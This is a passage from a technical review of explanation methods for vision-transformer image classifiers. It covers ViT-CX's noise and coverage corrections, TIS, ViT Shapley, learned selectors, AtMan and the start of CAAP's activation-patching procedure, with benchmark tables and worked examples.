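Grouping saves time, but it also gives unusual patterns more influence on the final map. If 300 feature maps merge into one mask, that mask counts once in the average, the same as a single feature map that resembled no other.

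### A hole in the shape of a goldfish

A mask made from a feature map can follow an object's outline exactly, so blacking out the object can leave its shape visible. RISE's blurry random masks mostly avoid this problem. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, ViT-B/16 classifies a photograph as "goldfish" with a probability of 0.998. When a mask blacks out the fish and keeps the background, the fish's colour and texture are gone but its silhouette remains, and the probability of "goldfish" is still 0.973. Taken at face value, that score would mean the background is almost sufficient for the prediction.

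This silhouette artefact, in which the hole supports the correct class, differs from the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found in ResNet-50, where black squares pushed the prediction towards unrelated classes. Xie and colleagues connect the artefact with earlier findings that vision transformers are good at recognising shapes.

Their remedy is to fill the hole with random noise, which breaks up the uniform black area. With a mask *M* and Gaussian noise *Z* (mean 0, standard deviation 0.1), they add

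$$\epsilon = (1 - M) \odot Z$$

to the masked image. Noise is strongest where the mask hides most and absent where the mask value is 1. Because noise may lower the score by itself, they also add it to the whole image and give back whatever probability it costs there:

$$s = f(X \odot M + \epsilon) + \left[f(X) - f(X + \epsilon)\right]$$

They compare the mask that hides the fish with one that keeps it:

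| Goldfish probability | Mask hides the fish | Mask keeps the fish |
|---|---|---|
| Masked image | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| Masked image with noise | 0.005 | 0.981 |
| Whole image with the same noise | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| Corrected impact *s* | 0.012 | 0.993 |

The correction removes the false evidence for the mask that hides the fish, giving a corrected impact of 0.005 + (0.998 − 0.991) = 0.012. The mask that keeps the fish still has a high corrected impact of 0.981 + (0.998 − 0.986) = 0.993, almost the same as without noise.

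The term in brackets only roughly corrects for the noise. It assumes that noise lowers the probability by the same amount for a masked image as for the whole image, but a probability near 1 changes less for the same drop in log-odds. Suppose the noise lowers the log-odds of goldfish, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 2 in both cases. The probability for the whole image then falls from 0.998 to 0.985, while the probability for a masked image at 0.60 falls to 0.17. The correction restores only 0.013 of the 0.43 that the masked image lost, and the rest lowers the mask's score. Masks that preserve only weak evidence may therefore score too low.

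### Causal overdetermination

The standard example of overdetermination in philosophy is a firing squad in which every soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner, so the death didn't depend on any one of them. White, Ngan and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They replaced segments of a chest X-ray with segments from a computer-generated healthy version and fitted a logistic regression to the classifier's output. With every segment replaced, the regression gave log-odds of −4.9 for disease, a probability of about 0.01. Restoring one segment raised the log-odds by 11.7 to 6.8, a probability of 0.999. Restoring a different segment alone also raised the probability above 0.99.

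A model that adds up effects on the probability can't describe this, because it would have to give each segment about 0.99 and would then predict a probability of nearly 2 when both are present. White and colleagues criticise LIME for this reason.

Kelly and Chockler use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definition of a cause, which deals with the problem by allowing several things to be a cause jointly. If either of two goldfish is enough for the prediction, the smallest change that alters the outcome is to hide both. The pair is then the cause, and each fish is part of it.

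Xie and colleagues argue that overdetermination is common in vision transformers. For 20.95% of the ImageNet validation images, the average impact score of the ViT-CX masks on ViT-B/16 was above 0.9, so most masks barely affected the prediction. The variance of the scores on these images averaged 0.036, about the same as if 96% of the scores were 1 and 4% were 0. If the scores follow that pattern, nearly all the information about where the evidence is comes from two or three of the 63 masks.

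However, a high average impact is weak evidence of overdetermination in White and colleagues' sense, which requires separate regions that are each sufficient for the prediction. ViT-CX masks are soft, so a value of 0.5 dims a pixel without hiding it. If most masks leave a single goldfish visible at half brightness, they may all score highly even though the image contains only one sufficient region. The 20.95% is better read as the share of images whose prediction persists under this kind of masking.

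### Correcting for pixel coverage

Whatever produces them, uniformly high scores cause trouble when a method adds up masks. Without a correction, the saliency of a pixel *x* is

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i M_i(x)$$

where *K* is the number of masks. A pixel that appears in more masks gets a larger total, even if those masks score no better than the others. Xie and colleagues call this pixel coverage bias. To show when it matters, they define a pixel's coverage as its average mask value, ρ(*x*) = (1/*K*) Σ *M*<sub>i</sub>(*x*), and write each score as the mean score μ plus a deviation β<sub>i</sub>. Substituting *s*<sub>i</sub> = μ + β<sub>i</sub> gives

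$$S(x) = \sum_i \beta_i M_i(x) + \mu K \rho(x)$$

Only the first part depends on which masks scored higher. When nearly every score is close to 1, the deviations are mostly tiny and μ is large, so the second part dominates and the map mainly shows coverage. For one photograph of a dogsled, the uncorrected map closely resembled the coverage map and failed to highlight the areas that mattered to the prediction.

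The solution is to divide by coverage:

$$S_c(x) = \frac{S(x)}{\rho(x)} = \sum_i \beta_i \frac{M_i(x)}{\rho(x)} + \mu K$$

The large term is now the same for every pixel and disappears when the map is rescaled. Two masks over three regions are enough to show the effect:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask A, impact 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mask B, impact 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Raw saliency | 1.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
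| Coverage | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corrected saliency | 1.85 | 1.90 | 1.80 |

The mean impact is 0.925, so coverage contributes 1.85, 0.925 and 0.925 to the raw values for the three regions, while the differences between the masks contribute only 0, 0.025 and −0.025. After rescaling, the raw map is 1, 0.05 and 0, which makes region 1 look like the only one that matters. The corrected map is 0.5, 1 and 0.

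Dividing the corrected values by *K* = 2 gives 0.925, 0.95 and 0.90. Each is the average impact of the masks that show that region, which is what RISE estimates. The correction matters more in ViT-CX because its masks systematically cover some parts of the image much more than others, whereas coverage in RISE varies only by chance.

In this example, rescaling turns average impacts of 0.90 and 0.95 into 0 and 1, so even a strongly overdetermined image can produce a map with full contrast.

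### Results on three transformers

Xie and colleagues tested ViT-CX on 5,000 random ImageNet validation images with ViT-B/16, DeiT-B (a variant with improved training) and the hierarchical Swin-B. For Swin-B, they took the feature maps from the second-to-last stage, where the grid is still 14 by 14, and used a stricter grouping threshold of 0.05, which left 95 masks on average. They compared ViT-CX with five attention-based methods, three mask-based methods and three gradient-based methods. The table shows a selection of these, including TAM (transition attention maps), the best of the attention-based methods.

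| Method | ViT-B Deletion | ViT-B Insertion | DeiT-B Deletion | DeiT-B Insertion | Swin-B Deletion | Swin-B Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.161 | 0.620 | 0.211 | 0.802 | 0.271 | 0.761 |
| TAM | 0.180 | 0.556 | 0.240 | 0.747 | n/a | n/a |
| Occlusion | 0.291 | 0.571 | 0.380 | 0.801 | 0.448 | 0.752 |
| RISE | 0.234 | 0.581 | 0.366 | 0.759 | 0.416 | 0.727 |
| Score-CAM | 0.291 | 0.471 | 0.439 | 0.576 | 0.424 | 0.641 |
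| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.456 | 0.250 | 0.743 | 0.356 | 0.693 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.174 | 0.438 | 0.231 | 0.528 | 0.369 | 0.505 |

ViT-CX has the best score in every column of the table, but some margins are small. The paper reports that ViT-CX's Deletion scores are 10% below the next best, but the table shows gaps of about 7% on ViT-B, 9% on DeiT-B and 24% on Swin-B, so the claim holds only for Swin-B. On Insertion, ViT-CX and occlusion are nearly tied on DeiT-B (0.802 and 0.801) and close on Swin-B (0.761 and 0.752). The paper gives no error margins for these scores.

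Differences that small could depend on the replacement value used in the test. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) scored several explanation methods on a vision transformer with nine replacement values. The Deletion rankings changed so much that the paper concludes the measure is unreliable, and the Insertion rankings changed somewhat too. The large gaps in Xie and colleagues' results are more informative. For DeiT-B, Occlusion may match ViT-CX on Insertion, but its Deletion score is far worse, at 0.380 against 0.211.

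ViT-CX also did best in the Pointing Game. On ViT-B it scored 86.4%, and the next best method, TAM, scored 77.9%. Grad-CAM came second on the other two models, with 79.2% to ViT-CX's 86.9% on DeiT-B and 88.5% to its 92.3% on Swin-B. Masks that follow the outlines of objects are well suited to this test.

### Which parts of the method matter

To find out what each component contributes, Xie and colleagues removed them in turn on DeiT-B and timed the results on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card:

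| Version | Masks | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing Game | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ViT-CX | 70 | 0.211 | 0.802 | 86.9% | 1.15 |
| No grouping | 768 | 0.232 | 0.810 | 85.5% | 8.23 |
| Random masks | 5,000 | 0.323 | 0.734 | 75.1% | 77.78 |
| No noise correction | 70 | 0.281 | 0.742 | 77.8% | 0.98 |
| No coverage correction | 70 | 0.303 | 0.727 | 74.4% | 1.12 |
| Neither correction | 70 | 0.339 | 0.686 | 67.6% | 0.95 |

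Grouping makes the method about seven times faster and barely changes its quality, with slightly better Deletion and slightly worse Insertion. Both corrections make a clear difference and add almost no computation. The coverage correction has the larger effect on all three scores, which is consistent with the argument that uneven coverage does most harm when scores are uniformly high.

The random masks received the same noise and coverage corrections, but 5,000 of them did worse than 70 masks from the embeddings, despite using nearly 68 times the computing time. So the shapes of the masks account for a good part of ViT-CX's advantage over RISE.

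### In what sense ViT-CX is causal

Each run on a masked image is an intervention. If one mask leaves the goldfish probability at 0.98 and another lowers it to 0.01, the masks caused the difference. This shows the impact of the image regions, not of the embeddings used to outline them, because ViT-CX directly changes only the pixels.

The difficulty arises in going from masks to pixels. Kelly and Chockler's causal model treats each pixel as a switch that can be turned on or off without affecting the others, so an experimenter can try any combination. ViT-CX tries about 63 combinations, determined by the content of the photograph. RISE chooses its combinations at random, which separates the effects of different regions. In ViT-CX, regions with similar embeddings tend to appear and disappear together, so their effects are harder to separate.

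Suppose a fish and the water plant beside it are bright in the same feature maps, so that ViT-CX ends up with only two masks:

| | Fish | Plant | Gravel | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Mask B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Average impact of the masks that show it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | |

The fish and the plant get the same value. A network would produce these scores whether it uses only the fish, uses only the plant, or needs both. Running the network with the fish visible and the plant hidden would help distinguish these cases, but neither mask does that.

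The coverage example has a similar weakness. Both masks show region 1, so the model is never run with it hidden, and its corrected value is just the average of all the scores. Region 1 could be the goldfish and the entire reason for the prediction, yet the correction moves it from the top of the map to the middle. The gap between regions 2 and 3 is also ambiguous. Each mask shows exactly one of them, so the gap could mean that region 2 helps the prediction or that region 3 harms it. In practice there are dozens of masks with intermediate values, which reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

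*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of explanation methods, points out that RISE is a Monte Carlo estimate. Using more masks therefore makes it more accurate. ViT-CX has a fixed set of masks for each image, so spending more computing time on repeated runs would only average out the added noise.

This is consistent with ViT-CX's good Deletion and Insertion scores, because a map that ranks the whole fish first will do well on those tests even if the network uses only the head. The scores support the claim that ViT-CX finds regions whose joint removal matters, but they are little evidence that differences between neighbouring pixels inside a region are causal.

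### Transformer input sampling

Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, keep the idea of taking masks from the embeddings but drop tokens instead of darkening pixels. There is then no replacement value to choose and no noise to add. Their method, TIS, has five steps on ViT-B/16:

1. Run the network once and collect the patch embeddings from every layer, not just the last. Twelve layers of 768 numbers give 9,216 feature maps.
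2. Reduce these to 1,024 representative maps with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. In each map, mark the 98 patches with the highest values, half of the 196.
4. Run the network on those 98 tokens alone, after adding the position vectors and before the first block, and record the class probability.
5. Give each patch the average probability over the runs that included it.

The last step applies the same coverage correction as ViT-CX. TIS also fixes the number of tokens at 98, whereas some ViT-CX masks leave much more of the image visible than others. But the embeddings still determine which patches appear together, so TIS has the same difficulty separating their effects. Because TIS drops tokens, silhouettes can remain and the method does not apply directly to Swin.

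TIS uses 1,024 forward passes, far more than ViT-CX, though each one processes only half the tokens. Englebert and colleagues report good results with as few as 128 masks.

They compared TIS and ViT-CX on 5,000 ImageNet images, computing Deletion and Insertion with four replacement values. On DeiT-B, TIS beat ViT-CX with all four. With the average colour, TIS scored 0.57 against 0.51 on Insertion and 0.15 against 0.20 on Deletion. With blur, the gaps were narrower, at 0.65 against 0.61 on Insertion and 0.40 against 0.42 on Deletion. In the Pointing Game, TIS scored about 82% on both ViT-B and DeiT-B, while ViT-CX scored 70%, below RISE on both networks. On DeiT-B, RISE also beat ViT-CX on Insertion with three of the four replacements and tied with it on blur. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ViT-CX had beaten RISE on all these measures.

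Integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, had slightly better Deletion scores than TIS on DeiT-B. Englebert and colleagues examined how this happened in a picture of a jacamar, a tropical bird. Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest deleted scattered points across the whole image. The model's class score fell quickly, but a person could still see the bird. Removing the pixels that TIS ranked highest covered the bird, and the class score fell more slowly. A low Deletion score can therefore come from disrupting the network as well as from finding the object.

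Englebert and colleagues also found a case where switching from probabilities to logits reversed the map. ViT-B classified a picture of a kite, the bird of prey, as "bald eagle" with a probability of 0.998 and gave "kite" only 0.0004. The TIS map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, but the map for "kite" highlighted the background. "Bald eagle" has almost all the probability while the bird is visible, so hiding the bird raises the probability of "kite". With logits, the "kite" map highlighted the bird, but the maps became less specific to one class.

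One of Wang and colleagues' Score-CAM examples includes a similarly unlikely class, a "tiger cat" with a probability of 0.2% next to a dog, and the probability-based map correctly highlighted the cat. The evidence for each class was a separate animal, so hiding the dog could only raise the cat's probability, whereas both classes in the kite picture depend on the same pixels.

### Later comparisons of ViT-CX and TIS

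The largest comparison of the two methods covers all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, ran it to evaluate a method of their own, which trains a separate network to produce maps that score well on Deletion and Insertion. They averaged each score over black, average-colour and blurred replacements and timed the methods on an NVIDIA RTX 4090. ViT-B/32 is the same design as ViT-B/16 with larger patches, so it has only 49 of them. These are the results for the predicted class:

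| Method | B/16 Deletion | B/16 Insertion | B/16 seconds | B/32 Deletion | B/32 Insertion | B/32 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 | 0.170 | 0.609 | 0.42 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.86 | 0.198 | 0.560 | 0.76 |
| TAM | 0.165 | 0.583 | 0.25 | 0.202 | 0.551 | 0.16 |

TIS does better than ViT-CX on both networks. This agrees with Englebert and colleagues' results, and the group that ran this comparison developed neither method. The order of ViT-CX and TAM is less stable. TAM does better on ViT-B/16, the reverse of what Xie and colleagues found, while ViT-CX does slightly better on ViT-B/32. Izadi and colleagues found that ViT-CX's rank also varied across four larger networks. It had the second-best difference between Insertion and Deletion on two of them and fell well behind several other methods on the other two.

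TIS takes about a third as long with 49 patches as with 196, because each run processes fewer tokens. ViT-CX speeds up only from 0.86 to 0.76 seconds, which suggests that it spends much of its time on other work, such as grouping the masks.

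## ViT Shapley: averaging a patch's effect over many subsets

ViT-CX and TIS can't separate the effects of a fish and a water plant that appear in all the same masks. Shapley values separate them by averaging the effect of adding each patch to every possible set of the others. Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For an image classifier, the players are the patches, and a group's winnings are the class probability when only that group is visible. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) introduced ViT Shapley, which trains a second transformer to predict these values in one pass.

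### The average over all orders

A patch's Shapley value is the average change in class probability when that patch is revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the patches one at a time. For example, a picture might contain three goldfish, each in its own patch, with a probability of 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 otherwise. The first fish revealed adds 0.8 and the other two add nothing. Each fish comes first in a third of the orders, so each one's patch has a Shapley value of 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27.

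With *d* patches, and *v*(*S*) for the class probability when only the set *S* is visible, the value of patch *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The binomial coefficient counts the sets of each size, so the formula averages the effect of patch *i* over all sets of each size, then averages those results over the *d* possible sizes. For a goldfish, the average for each size is 0.8 when no other fish is visible and 0 when one or two are.

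RISE weights the sets differently. If a coin flip decides whether each fish is visible, the other two are both hidden a quarter of the time, so each fish has an average effect of 0.2. These effects add up to 0.6, although the three fish together raise the probability by 0.8. With a coin flip for each of 196 patches, nearly all masks would show between 77 and 119 patches, whereas Shapley values give images with 5 visible patches as much total weight as images with 98.

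As *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes, only the Shapley value has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the whole image minus the score with nothing visible.
- Symmetry: two patches that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Null player: a patch that never changes the score gets zero.
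- Linearity: if one score is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

These properties govern how to divide the score but not how to obtain *v*(*S*), and a poor choice of *v* gives poor values. Attention flow, which traces attention through the layers, also produces Shapley values, but for a game in which the patches' contributions simply add up. Covert and colleagues object that such a game can't represent interactions between patches, such as the redundancy among the goldfish.

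Calculating exact Shapley values for 196 patches would require running the network on 2^196 (about 10^59) subsets of patches. KernelSHAP, a standard estimator, samples some of these subsets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients approach the Shapley values. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed 300,000 to 1.2 million runs of a ViT-Base model to converge, which took between 30 minutes and 2 hours per image.

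### Training a network to predict the values

ViT Shapley does most of this work in advance:

1. Make a copy of the classifier and train it on partly hidden images. The copy sees a random set of patches, with attention to the others blocked, and learns to reproduce the original classifier's output for the whole image.
2. Train a second transformer, the explainer, which takes the whole image and gives a value to every patch for every class. The adapted copy from step 1 supplies the scores for partly hidden images.
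3. For a new image, run the explainer once.

Covert and colleagues removed random patches to test whether the first step, training the network to handle missing patches, was necessary. With less than a quarter of the image missing, most removal methods changed the output little, even without this training. When more was missing, the output of networks without the training drifted away from the original prediction, even if attention to the removed patches was blocked. After training, filling patches with zeros worked about as well as blocking attention. In these tests, the training mattered more than the removal method.

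The explainer learns without ever seeing a true Shapley value. For a class *y*, with *g* for the adapted copy, its training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(g_y(x_S) - g_y(x_\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2\right]$$

over random images and sets. The values in each set should add up to the amount by which that set raises the score. Training draws sets of size *k* with probability proportional to 1/(*k*(*d* − *k*)), which favours very small and very large sets. It also forces the values to satisfy efficiency. If they add up to 0.7 when the total should be 0.8, every patch gets an extra 0.1/196.

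The goldfish example shows why this works. Giving one fish the full 0.8 and the others nothing produces a loss of 0.32, while giving each fish 0.27 produces a loss of 0.18, the lowest of any division. The loss can't reach zero because sums of fixed values can't match the effect of every subset when each fish is sufficient alone.

Covert and colleagues prove that the average distance between the explainer's values and the true ones is at most

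$$\sqrt{2H_{d-1}(L - L^*)}$$

where *H*<sub>195</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/195 ≈ 5.85 for 196 patches and *L*\* is the loss of the exact values. Nobody knows *L*\* in practice, so the bound justifies the training objective but can't show how wrong a particular map is. A direct check on 100 images compared the explainer with converged KernelSHAP. The correlation was nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 on average for the others. Standard KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 runs per image to match that accuracy.

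### Results on three datasets

The experiments used ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), MURA (X-rays labelled normal or abnormal) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds). Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley with attention maps, gradient methods, relevance propagation (LRP), RISE and leave-one-out, which removes a single patch at a time. These are some of the scores for the correct class:

| Method | ImageNette Insertion | ImageNette Deletion | MURA Insertion | MURA Deletion |
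|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

On ImageNette, even a random patch order scores 0.951 on Insertion, which leaves little room for improvement, so Deletion separates the methods better. On Pets, RISE and ViT Shapley nearly tied on Insertion (0.946 and 0.945), but ViT Shapley had the better (lower) Deletion score, 0.388 against 0.505. Converged KernelSHAP reached 0.990 on Insertion and 0.589 on Deletion for 100 ImageNette images, so more accurate Shapley values would probably improve the scores.

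ViT Shapley was also clearly better than the other methods at explaining incorrect classes. Revealing patches in the order it ranked them gave an average Insertion score of 0.093 for these classes on ImageNette, compared with 0.023 for RISE and 0.005 for a random order.

The adapted copy produced all these scores, which favours ViT Shapley because its explainer was trained to predict that copy's output. Covert and colleagues therefore repeated a removal test with a separately trained network, and ViT Shapley still did best. But when they retrained a classifier on images with patches removed, several other methods were better at finding patches whose removal lowered accuracy. They attribute this to the shape and position of the missing areas, which can reveal the class. After they removed the position vectors, ViT Shapley again caused the fastest drop in accuracy when few patches were missing.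 None of these tests ran the original classifier on images with patches removed.

### Is the adapted copy still the same model?

Training the copy creates a problem for causal claims. Covert and colleagues show that a perfectly trained copy would output the original classifier's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches. This amounts to filling the hidden patches with whatever usually accompanies the visible ones, and Janzing and colleagues argue against this kind of replacement.

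Their function *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ shows the consequence. The two inputs always agree in the data, so a perfect copy given only *x*₂ = 1 outputs 1, just as it would if given only *x*₁ = 1. With neither input visible, it outputs ½. Revealing either input first raises the output by ½, and revealing the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of ¼, although *f* does not depend on *x*₂. If the hidden input were replaced without regard to the visible one, *x*₁ would get ½ and *x*₂ would get 0.

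A classifier might likewise recognise polar bears only from the animal itself, while its adapted copy learns to predict "polar bear" from snow alone. Covert and colleagues report that their maps often highlight the face of a man holding a tench, or the sky around a parachute, and conclude that the model is prone to such confounders. That may be right, but the copy could also have learned these associations during its own training.

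Training the classifier on partly hidden images from the start avoids the need for a copy. With a classifier trained this way, ViT Shapley still beat RISE on ImageNette, scoring 0.988 against 0.982 on Insertion and 0.736 against 0.793 on Deletion. Training this way doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing network.

*Gnothi Seauton* (2024) introduces AutoGnothi, which avoids full fine-tuning because a fully fine-tuned classifier may no longer be the same model. AutoGnothi freezes the classifier and trains a narrow side network that takes the classifier's internal states as input. The classifier's predictions stay the same, and the explainer has 2.4 million trainable parameters instead of 105 million. On ImageNette, AutoGnothi scored 0.987 on Insertion and 0.795 on Deletion, slightly better than ViT Shapley's 0.984 and 0.812 in the same experiment. But a trained side network still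 supplies the scores for partly hidden images, so AutoGnothi can also give credit to patches that the classifier ignores.

### Cost, scale and opacity

Training the explainer took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA on two RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. The trained explainer then took 10 milliseconds per image, compared with 8.2 seconds for RISE. In 19 hours, the same two cards could run RISE on roughly 16,700 images, or KernelSHAP to convergence on 19 to 76. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many images need explaining and whether a RISE map would be good enough.

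Xie and colleagues object that the computation required had limited ViT Shapley to small datasets, leaving its performance on ImageNet hard to assess. They add that the explainer is itself a black box that may need explaining. The comparison with KernelSHAP checked the explainer against measurements, but only on 100 images from one dataset. For a new image, the explainer predicts what many interventions would show without performing any, and it may be wrong on images unlike those in its training set.

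### The figure of 0.294

In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) compared BiCAM, their own gradient-based method, with other methods but left out ViT Shapley, partly because it "achieves only 0.294" for faithfulness on ImageNette. They define faithfulness as the area under the curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. This is essentially Insertion minus Deletion, because removing the least important patches first is Insertion run backwards. They don't explain where 0.294 comes from, but it equals the difference between Covert and colleagues' Insertion and Deletion scores, 0.985 − 0.691.

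The two groups measured this difference under very different conditions:

| | Covert and colleagues | Su and Luo |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNette, 10 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Removal | attention blocked, adapted copy | patches set to zero |
| Attention rollout | 0.058 | 0.269 |
| LRP | 0.188 | 0.340 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.294 | not tested |
| BiCAM | not tested | 0.382 |

Both groups used the same transformer version of LRP, but it scored nearly twice as high in Su and Luo's experiment. A network trained to handle missing patches, with only ten classes to tell apart, keeps its prediction much longer as patches are removed, which leaves a smaller possible gap between the two curves. ViT Shapley's 0.294 was the best result in its own experiment, and the same calculation gives it 0.664 on MURA, so the 0.294 is not evidence that ViT Shapley is less faithful than BiCAM. Covert and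 colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score of 0.711 on ImageNette, but that is the correlation between the patch values and the effects of removing random sets of patches.

Su and Luo's other objections are that each dataset needs its own training and that the explainer couldn't scale to 1,000 classes.

### Cheaper Shapley estimates

*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) reduces the computation needed for training by training the explainer on rough KernelSHAP estimates. The trained explainer's errors were much smaller than those in the estimates because random errors partly cancel across many images.

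In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) avoid training a new explainer for every dataset. They use classifiers such as CLIP, which match images to descriptions of the classes. They fine-tune one copy to classify ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and another to do the same while also reproducing patch values from a method such as SHAP. Subtracting the first copy's weights from the second's gives an "explainability vector", which they add to the weights of a model fine-tuned on other images. The same vector improved explanations on ten other datasets and largely preserved accuracy. However, the method changes the weights of the model it explains. Its training also rescales every map to the same mean and spread, so the model learns the pattern of the values but not their total,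 and efficiency no longer holds.

Other methods reduce the number of subsets without training an explainer. *ShapBPT* (2026) and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) divide the image into nested regions and calculate Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped features. For 50 features arranged as 2 × 5 × 5, O-Shap needs 2^12 = 4,096 evaluations instead of about 2^50. By the same count, 196 patches arranged as 4 × 7 × 7 would need 2^18 = 262,144, close to what KernelSHAP uses, so this reduction alone isn't enough for a full patch map. The values also depend on how the image is divided.

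The approach extends beyond classifiers. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* treats the words of a question and the parts of an image as players in one game to measure how much each contributes to a model's answer.

### Learned selectors

Some trained explainers skip Shapley values and learn which patches to keep. In *Learning to Explain*, Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023) add a small network that scores each patch to a copy of the classifier. Their method, LTX, learns to hide as much of the image as possible without changing the prediction, so it aims to keep only evidence sufficient for that prediction. It trains on just 1,000 images, one per ImageNet class, then makes up to 25 adjustments for each image it explains. It can keep the version that scores best on a chosen evaluation measure, which makes a good result on that measure less informative.

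*Causality for Inherently Explainable Transformers* (Khanal, Brodie and colleagues, 2022) builds the selector into the classifier. Its model, CAT-XPLAIN, has an extra token that picks a fixed number of patches, and training rewards picking patches whose removal lowers the class probability. In distinguishing the digits 3 and 8, the 5% of patches it picked reproduced its full-image prediction 93.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a separately trained selector. Learning to select patches reduced the model's accuracy, most noticeably in distinguishing birds from trucks, where it fell from 89.5% to between 82.5% and 84.7%. All three tests had only two classes.

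Learned explainers can work at the scale of ImageNet. Schinagl and colleagues trained an explainer called AHA on the full training set. On ViT-B/16 it scored 0.138 on Deletion and 0.611 on Insertion, the two measures it optimises, and took 16 milliseconds per image. It was about 70 times faster than TIS, with slightly better Deletion and slightly worse Insertion. Three extra training steps on each image improved Deletion to 0.122 and Insertion to 0.649 but raised the time to 0.55 seconds. AHA's maps follow object outlines closely, but it uses features from DINOv3, a different and larger vision transformer. The sharp outlines may therefore reflect what DINOv3 can distinguish rather than what the classifier uses.

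## CAAP: copying patch activations into a blank image

The methods so far hide or reveal parts of the image and run the network on what is left. Izadi and colleagues see two problems with this. Because of overdetermination, removing a single patch understates its importance, and a patch shown alone in a blank image loses its context. For example, a few orange scales might support "goldfish" only in combination with the fin beside them. Their method, Causal Attribution via Activation Patching (CAAP), therefore runs the network on the whole photograph first. It then copies the activations for one small area into a run on a blank image and records the resulting class score.

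### AtMan: turning down the attention to a token

*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) had already intervened in the model's layers instead of changing the pixels. It weakens the attention that one token receives by multiplying the token's attention scores by 1 − *f* before the softmax, in every layer and head. The paper uses *f* = 0.9, which shrinks the scores to a tenth. The token's importance is the resulting increase in the model's loss on the target output.

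In the earlier example, three tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppressing the first token lowers its score to 0.2 and its weight to 0.25. But because suppression multiplies the score, it has no effect on a token with a score of 0, and it increases the attention to a token with a negative score.

To deal with redundant evidence, AtMan also suppresses tokens that resemble the chosen one. It multiplies another token's scores by 1 − *fs* if the cosine similarity *s* between the two tokens' embeddings is at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.8 gives a factor of 0.28. In an image with two similar goldfish, AtMan would suppress both, so the loss would rise even if either fish alone is enough for the prediction.

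Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on models that describe images in words, not on image classifiers. On 27,871 photographs, its maps matched human outlines of the named object with a mean average precision of 65.5, compared with 60.5 for integrated gradients, the next best method. This score measures agreement with people, so it is weak evidence of faithfulness to the model.

### Activation patching

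Unlike AtMan, which weakens a token's influence, activation patching replaces the token's content. It comes from research on the inner workings of language models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the sentences "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence and overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark.

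Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether the originals were necessary. If either of two components is enough on its own, the sufficiency test finds both and the necessity test finds neither. If both are required, only the necessity test finds them.

CAAP copies patch activations from the photograph into a blank image, so it tests whether those activations are sufficient for the prediction. If the photograph shows two goldfish and either alone would be enough, CAAP should give credit to both. Sufficiency tests have more difficulty with evidence that works only in combination. For such evidence, CAAP relies on the network having already combined it inside the copied tokens.

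### How CAAP computes a map

ViT-L/16 has 24 blocks and, on a 224-pixel image, 196 patches. On this network, CAAP works as follows:

1. Run the network on the photograph and save the vector of every patch token at every layer.
2. Do the same with a plain white image.
3. Choose a patch and take the 3 by 3 group of patches centred on it.
4. Start a new run in which the group's tokens hold their vectors from the photograph through layer 16, two thirds of the way up. All other patch tokens hold their vectors from the white image.
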